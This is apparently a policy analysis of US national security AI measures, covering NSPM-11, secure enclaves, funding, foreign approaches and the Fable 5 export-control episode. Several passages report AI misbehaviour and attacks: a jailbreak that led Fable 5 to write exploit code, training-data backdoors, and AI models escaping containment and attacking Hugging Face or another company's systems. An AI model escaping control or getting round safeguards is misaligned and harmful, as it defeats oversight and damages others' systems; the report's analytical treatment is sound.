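The planned facilities are meant to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and the roadmap should also include a test range for trying out AI on national security tasks. The word "operating" suggests inference. If planners read it that way, a center like the one RAND proposes might be enough. An agency that used its permission to develop a frontier model would need a much larger site.

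### Where its aims support one another

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable an AI system their staff depend on, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this through "contractual clauses or other means". But a supplier that has agreed by contract not to switch off a model still has the capability to do so, even though the government can then sue. An agency that runs its own copy of the weights on its own machines doesn't have to rely on the supplier's promise, so secure facilities are the surer way to meet this requirement.

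A vendor-run classified cloud meets it only in part, because the vendor's staff still manage the machines.

The exchanges between enclaves could speed up access. If six agencies each needed 40 staff-weeks to test a new model, the total would be 240. If one agency did the full test and the other five each spent five staff-weeks on local checks, the total would be 65. The agencies could also get the model at about the same time, instead of waiting their turn with a small group of qualified testers. This depends on the agencies accepting one another's results, which is presumably why the memorandum also orders standard testing methods.

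Helping companies protect their models is useful to agencies too. Someone who steals a commercial model can study a private copy for months, looking for questions it answers wrongly or hidden instructions it will follow. If an agency uses the same model inside an enclave, the thief has learned how to mislead the agency without breaking into the enclave.

The help offered in the memorandum includes intelligence about threats, simulated attacks, better security at data centers and assistance with vetting staff. The vetting assistance could make up for the limits of a company's own background checks. The memorandum also offers joint research on security "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", which is roughly what Nevo asked for. But it covers only "willing" companies, so it has no effect on a company that would rather save the money.

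### Where its aims conflict

The most common conflict for agencies will be between speed and testing. The memorandum calls for models without delay and for "rigorous security and functionality measures". A quick test can catch a model that crashes or gives foolish answers, but it probably won't catch a backdoor that someone planted in the training data.

The approval rule could also delay updates, since the memorandum doesn't define a material change. An agency that trusts a fixed set of tests could avoid much of the delay by agreeing in advance to accept any update that passes them, while keeping the old version ready in case the new one fails.

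Another provision could leave agencies without access to the best model. It requires them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

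Breaking Defense describes the result as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, with an exemption for its Mythos model, which the NSA was using. But an agency that depends on a one-year waiver can't safely build a long-term system around the model, and other suppliers now know they could lose their government business over a dispute about terms.

Sharing between enclaves also makes it harder to keep secrets in separate compartments. A model trained on one agency's secret files may reveal them to another agency's staff, though an unaltered commercial model doesn't carry this risk. A poisoned model could also spread much faster through an exchange than if each agency imported its own copy. The exchanges would be safest if they carried only unaltered commercial models and test results, while the secret files stayed in separate libraries for models to search.

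The memorandum does much less to move knowledge out of classified projects. Agencies that customize or develop AI are to share it "across the national security enterprise" where possible, which gives a method found on a classified project a route to other agencies but not to a university or start-up. The only results clearly meant for publication are the security practices and, where appropriate, the testing methods. The memorandum also dropped the 2024 plan to give university researchers computing power, though other programs may continue that work.

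### What happened after the deadlines?

Neither the computing roadmap nor the purchasing changes seems to have been made public as of early December. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the roadmap among the 120-day tasks, but even that later deadline passed two months ago. The agencies may have finished both on time without publishing them. The memorandum orders officials to "develop" the roadmap but not to release it, and a list of planned secret facilities would be useful to foreign spies.

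The White House has kept similar work private. It finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its August 1 deadline, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Such secrecy makes planning harder for a company deciding whether to build an accredited data center, which would like to know how much capacity the government wants, at what level of security and by when.

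A week after NSPM-11, the president signed a related order that did become public, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the security of the government's most sensitive systems. It coordinates with the computing roadmap and asks accredited cloud providers for their security baselines, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Agencies also have to keep a yearly inventory of the national security systems they own or run, which should help planners find out how much computing the agencies already have.

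The Pentagon issued new guidance on buying AI on October 20, but for a different goal. The guidance carries out a 2025 order against "woke AI" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Before buying a language model, officials must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether the model is truthful and politically neutral. The guidance includes templates that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

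The guidance could still slow some purchases. It acknowledges that suppliers closer to the original developer will generally have more information. A small company that builds a tool on somebody else's open model may know little about how the developer trained it, yet NSPM-11 directs agencies to use this sort of supplier.

Even so, approvals appear to be getting faster. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that industry participants said the Pentagon had cut the time to approve an AI system for classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months. The old figure is consistent with the long wait for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government clouds. But the improvement came after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in the spring and needed new suppliers quickly, so NSPM-11 didn't cause it. Three months is also well over the 30-day target, though later models could be approved faster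 if most of that time goes into admitting the supplier.

In October, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described a bill that would have the Pentagon create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. If the reports cover faults found in use, they could replace some of the feedback that developers lose when their models run in secure facilities.

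### Who pays for the secure computing?

NSPM-11 provides no money. Its paragraph on computing facilities is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so building them depends on Congress.

On June 24, the White House requested $87.6 billion in emergency spending, $67.1 billion of it for defense, mostly because of the war with Iran. The request included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs. It was also an early chance to fund the June AI directives, but it set aside no money for them. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown, according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*.

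Lackey explains that military commands mostly buy AI tools out of the same accounts that pay for training, repairs and flying hours. The war had already drained those accounts, and the Navy was cutting exercises. A command that wanted a better AI planning tool would have had to give up something else to pay for it. Commercial access therefore also has a cost, even when the model is ready and approved.

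Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he says the company has an interest in more funding. His figures on the request are easy to check. His conclusion that Congress must create a separate budget line is more debatable, because the Pentagon can pay for AI out of broader accounts and may have spent money on it without labeling it as AI.

The 2027 defense budget is similarly unclear. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, though the recommendation is not law. That total includes $92 billion above the president's regular annual request for areas the committee considers critical. The areas listed include munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding, but not AI computing. The list isn't exhaustive, and a secure data center could appear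 elsewhere, since Congress funds military construction and nuclear weapons programs through other bills.

More broadly, the committee objects that the administration moved long-term purchases into one-time funding, which gives companies little reason to invest in new production. Agencies had also committed only half of an earlier one-time package almost a year after it passed. The committee's objection applies to data centers too, because a secure AI facility needs new chips every few years, as well as guards, power and cleared technicians. A facility built with one-time money could be left with outdated machines.

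Private companies seem to be moving faster. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on its government cloud regions, almost ten times the whole "cybersecurity and autonomy" item, although it will spread the money over several years. Six days after NSPM-11, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army had asked companies for ideas on data centers and other projects, received 200 proposals and was going ahead. If suppliers pay for the buildings, agencies get them sooner and need less money from Congress, but they also end up depending on the buildings' owners, which is the problem NSPM-11 was meant to solve.

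In August, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) said efforts to protect sensitive research must not involve "unduly slowing the pace of innovation", but it gives no test for "unduly". The strategy accompanies the research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028, so any new money it leads to won't arrive before October 2027.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's national laboratories have gone further than most agencies in working with AI companies. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so that scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories could use it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to combine the laboratories' data and supercomputers with commercial AI. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations,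 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Some of the partnerships also cover hardware. Reuters reported in October 2025 that, under a deal with the chipmaker AMD, the department hosts new supercomputers, the companies provide the machines and much of the money, and both sides share the computing power. Scientists get modern chips years before a normal government purchase might deliver them. In return, the companies get space, electricity and difficult scientific problems to test their systems on.

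NSPM-11 builds on this by directing the energy secretary to use the mission for national security work, "including through partnerships with the private sector". Nuclear weapons scientists could then get commercial models through organizations that have handled secret data for 80 years.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, warns that the partnerships give attackers more ways to get in. Each partner brings employees, software and accounts, any one of which a spy could exploit. A spy could reach a well-secured laboratory through a company with weak security. Combining datasets adds to the risk, because a single break-in could expose material once held in separate archives.

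The order that launched the mission addresses some of these risks. It calls for strict security standards for outside collaborators and compliance with classification and export rules. How well that works depends on the system's design. A company that delivers a copy of its model and then leaves adds a risk at delivery, while one whose engineers log in every day to adjust the model adds a risk all year. The three-tier design that laboratory staff have discussed would limit the damage by keeping the original data out of the model's reach, but only if the data is labeled correctly.

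The warning is therefore a better argument for limiting partners' access than for excluding them. Without these partners, the laboratories could no longer use the best models and could not realistically build equivalents.

### Supporters and critics of NSPM-11

The administration mainly argues that the old rules slowed agencies down and left them dependent on one supplier. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 blames the 2024 memorandum for "ideological mandates" and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The Pentagon did depend on Anthropic for classified AI, but the memorandum's text gives little support for blaming it for that dependence, since it called for a competitive market and a wide choice of systems. The Pentagon more likely came to depend on Anthropic because it was the first company to get through a slow approval process. If so, faster approvals will do more to prevent dependence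 than rescinding the memorandum did.

Outside the administration, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that usually campaigns for stronger AI rules, also welcomed the memorandum's plans to update military AI policies and hire more technical experts (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The memorandum contains more safeguards than its critics might suggest, such as testing requirements and a yearly review of agency policies.

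The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy rights, thinks these safeguards have little substance. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

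Enclaves make the privacy objection harder to answer. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. But when a model runs on a secret network, the public can't see what officials ask it, and under the new terms the developer can't refuse a use it considers abusive. That leaves oversight to inspectors, courts and congressional committees with the right clearances. The governance policy due in September was supposed to include reporting requirements, and it would be a good place to give those overseers access to usage records.

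The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since supporters mostly want officials to get better models sooner, while critics worry about what officials will do with them. An agency could satisfy both by importing new models quickly and keeping strict records of their use. That would take some effort, but much less than choosing between an air gap and an internet connection.

### China's military–civil fusion

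Under Xi Jinping, China made "military–civil fusion" a national strategy in the mid-2010s. The strategy encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, people and facilities. American officials often describe it as a system in which the military can use any company's work.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that had won at least two, most were companies outside the traditional defense industry, many of them founded since 2010. But the biggest individual winners were still mainly state-owned defense groups and the research institutions close to them.

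The Chinese military therefore gets commercial AI from a wide range of suppliers, much of it the way the Pentagon does, by advertising for bids and signing contracts. Chinese companies also need official approval to handle secrets, which keeps some of them out. Kania and Laskai argued in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security that the policy was partly a response to poor cooperation between the two sectors, so its existence doesn't show that they cooperate well. The contract data is newer and suggests some improvement, but it covers only published awards and probably omits the most secret work.

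The United States and China differ most in companies' ability to refuse government demands. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms and challenge the consequences in court, but a Chinese company has no comparable protection if its government insists.

Open models reduce the need for such pressure. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms banned military use, but the researchers had the weights and didn't need Meta's help. Reuters later found Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models are also open. Any enclave can copy an open model onto its isolated network on the day of release, and a Chinese enclave can do this with an American company's model as easily as an American enclave can.

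### France's sovereign approach

France has put more weight on national control. Its armed forces ministry set up an AI agency in 2024 and ordered a supercomputer for secret military work. The machine has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearances maintain it. The military can use it to train models on secret data and run them, so France is building some of the capacity that NSPM-11 only calls for officials to plan.

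The ministry doesn't expect to develop every model itself. In January 2026, it announced an agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, that lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. A foreign government can't easily cut off access to a French model running on that infrastructure, and Mistral has strong reasons to stay on good terms with its own government.

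By relying on Mistral, France gives up some capability, because Mistral's models trail the leading American ones on most public tests. A French analyst using Mistral's newest model on the day it comes out could still have a weaker tool than an American analyst using a model that is several months old. France could narrow the gap by also using American models, but it would then depend on companies that answer to the US government.

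The supercomputer doesn't make France fully independent, because the ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, working with the French telecommunications company Orange, to supply it. An air gap lets France keep using the machine if relations with the United States get worse, but it doesn't guarantee that France could buy the next one.

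## What happens when a commercial model itself is walled off?

France is paying for its own military AI partly so that no foreign government can cut it off. In June 2026, the United States barred all foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and American customers lost access to them as well. With this kind of barrier, a commercial model runs on its developer's servers as usual, but the government or the developer limits who can use it because of what it can do, especially in hacking.

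### Limited release of Mythos Preview

Developers began limiting access themselves. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it worried about disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company offered it only to selected defenders, through a program named Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access.

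The program was meant to give defenders a head start, because a flaw is much less useful to attackers once the software's maker has fixed it. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release. These counts suggest that a few months of restricted access can be worth having, though they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

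Everyone outside the program had to wait for access. A small hospital benefits when a partner fixes software that the hospital also uses, such as Linux, but nobody in the program is checking the hospital's own software. RUSI sees countries other than the United States as the main losers, although Anthropic widened access on June 2, partly to include more European organizations. Some security researchers who got special access to frontier models were unsure what they were allowed to test. There is also no agreed standard for how much access an outside evaluator needs. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

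### The June 2 executive order

Mythos was part of the reason President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified testing. The NSA director decides which models qualify.

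A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners" that it and officials choose together. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

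Government reviewers can see a model before any customer does, but this early access is for review and doesn't put the model on a classified network. An analyst who uses such a network may get the model months after everyone else.

The order could also help some of the defenders that Glasswing left out. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

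### How Anthropic lost and regained Fable 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended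 both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that this was ordinary defensive work. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if the government recalled every model over a jailbreak this narrow, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws, and several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

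Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat these tests. If the results are right, the directive kept hundreds of millions of people from using Fable 5 but did not take this particular ability away from attackers. The government may have had other evidence that it did not share.

Access came back in stages. On June 26, a second letter lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. It also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Customers could use it again on July 1, nearly three weeks after losing access.

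By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so customers still face some disruption after getting the model back. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to score jailbreaks. One proposed criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on this.

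### Why is a nationality rule so hard to apply?

An AI company usually knows which account sent a request, but not who typed it. Suppose a trucking firm in Ohio pays a start-up for a scheduling tool that sends requests to Fable 5. Anthropic sees the start-up's account and the start-up sees the trucking firm's, but neither knows that the dispatcher typing the requests is Canadian.

Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't solve this, because an address shows roughly where a user is, not their citizenship. The block would let in the Canadian in Ohio and shut out an American on a business trip to Paris. Anthropic could ask for passports, but that would take time and would identify only the person who opened the account, not others who share it. If 7% of users were foreign nationals, spread randomly among accounts, an account with 20 users would have a 77% chance of including at least one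 (1 − 0.93^20).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says that autonomous agents add to the problem. An agent might call the model overnight while doing a job for a whole team. Some business software also switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could break the rule without choosing to use Fable 5.

The rule is just as disruptive within the developer's own company. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if the person works in California. Many of the leading companies' technical staff are foreign citizens, and a research team normally shares code, test results and AI assistants. To keep some team members away from one model, the company would have to check every tool that can reach it.

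For two weeks, the directive barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from both models, when the company needed people to study the jailbreak and build a better safeguard. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work was lost. A company that had planned for such a rule could have set up separate teams and systems, as the SL5 draft requires for other reasons, but Anthropic had no time to do so.

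### Is the government's scheme voluntary?

At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group of partners the government had vetted. This came two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, OpenAI said it did not want such vetting to become standard practice in the long run. RANE thinks such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

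The order doesn't force companies to cooperate, but a company that has seen the Fable 5 directive may find it hard to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

The framework for carrying out the scheme is also hard to judge, because officials finished it in August and have kept it private. According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), few government employees would have access to a model during the review, and agencies would store it in high-security environments and log who used it. These are sensible precautions against theft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed basic unanswered questions, such as which models it covers, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's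 New De Facto AI*.

Secrecy favors the companies that officials invite to meetings. A small developer that has never seen the rules can't easily decide whether to join, and it can't tell whether larger competitors are getting approval faster. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). RUSI contrasts the American scheme with EU law, which lists the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models. Publishing the exact hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them, but that is no reason to hide the deadlines, the selection of partners or the means of appeal.

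### Should open models be exempt?

The June order makes no exception for open models, but the August framework does not cover them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework is not meant to restrict open models once developers have released them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials might add open models later.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that publishing a model's weights does not make the model any safer. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test through an outside contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and doing so would exempt that version from review under the framework as reported.

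Reviewers can test what an open model can do without its safeguards, which is close to what the order's hacking benchmark is meant to measure. This makes review possible despite the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy responds to that objection by pointing out that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests because a closed model's developer can watch for abuse and close accounts.

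It is harder to decide what to do if an open model fails. Once the weights are online, people around the world can copy them within minutes, and a US ban might stop only those who obey it. MacCarthy answers that most users get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the big American clouds, which a ban could reach. He concedes that it could not easily reach foreign servers and wants the United States to work with China on this. A source who spoke to Axios doubted that a scheme based on earning Washington's goodwill would have any effect there: "China doesn't care about that."

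The difficulty of recalling open models strengthens the argument for reviewing them before release. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody could do that to an open model. However, if only American developers take part, a review would delay their open models but not Chinese ones. Businesses and enclaves that want a model they can run themselves would then have more reason to choose a Chinese one.

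### Keeping the best models inside the company

A developer can also decide not to release a model. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

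OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company announced a policy of internal-only models. The report shows that employees were taking the idea seriously, but not how many supported it.

Anthropic's point is strong. An internal model can still escape, and it may have better access to the company's computers than any customer would. The two OpenAI models that escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to a Hugging Face analysis cited by The Daily Signal. Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers, but it protects much less against the model itself or a spy inside the company.

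Classified agencies now get commercial models later than the public does, but if a developer reserved a model for internal use, its customers would be the ones who lag. Suppose the public gets each model six months after the developer starts using it, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days. The developer's model could then handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the public's. If release were permanently banned, the gap would grow until the developer or a competitor sold something better. A developer that mainly uses AI for its own research might accept this for a long time.

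Many smaller firms build products on other companies' models, and they would have to use older ones. They might also have to compete with the developer, which could use its private model to write software or design drugs and sell only the results. The public would still benefit from those results, but the developer would decide which problems to work on. Thousands of businesses with access to the model would probably think of uses that one company would miss.

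Outside researchers could no longer test the model or study its effects on ordinary users. Invited evaluators such as METR could do some of this work, but they would depend on the developer for access and permission to publish. The Fable 5 case shows why it matters who can test a model. Researchers at Amazon found a weakness that thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, governments and private organizations had not prevented.

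Public oversight might suffer most, because many rules apply only when a company releases something. The June order offers government access during the 30 days before a developer plans to release a covered model to other partners. If the developer never plans a release, that period never begins. The developer could still ask officials to assess the model but would have less reason to. To oversee the most capable AI, lawmakers would therefore need rules based on what a model can do or how a company uses it internally.

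### Can the government classify private AI research?

The government has limited power to make privately funded research secret. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That includes work under many government contracts, but generally not a training method that a company invents with its own money. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use more commercial AI but does not change this limit.

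Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act can make nuclear information secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside the government. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher consider this a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect a similar law for AI to face a serious free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

A rule against publishing research would be a "prior restraint", meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use might meet that test, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already withholding their cryptographic findings by choice. A paper on training a model with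 10% less compute almost certainly would not meet it, even if a foreign rival would find the paper useful. University research has the firmest protection, and courts might protect commercial research somewhat less.

The government could restrict models more easily than ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish. A district court treated software as a topic of speech and agreed that the government's licensing rule restrained that speech. By Mark and Scher's account, an appeals court then distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Weights are closer to machine instructions, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. The Supreme Court never ruled on the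 case, so the law is still unsettled.

Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models more readily than a ban on papers, provided developers can challenge decisions through fair procedures. Either policy would probably need a new law, because under the "major questions" doctrine courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Even with a law, the usual process for writing regulations may be too slow for AI.

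The Fable 5 directive avoided that process by relying on existing export law. Mayer Brown identifies two provisions behind it, one on emerging technologies that are essential to national security and one on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The second names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the directive applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

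An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also demanded an explanation. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether officials had followed the required process for consulting other agencies and the public, and whether other available models had the same abilities. Withdrawing the controls restored access but left both questions unanswered, and the department did not rule out using the same powers again.

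None of these limits stops researchers from keeping their own work secret. In 1940, before the US government had a large atomic bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues began withholding their papers. One reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy helped because the paper might have corrected their mistake.
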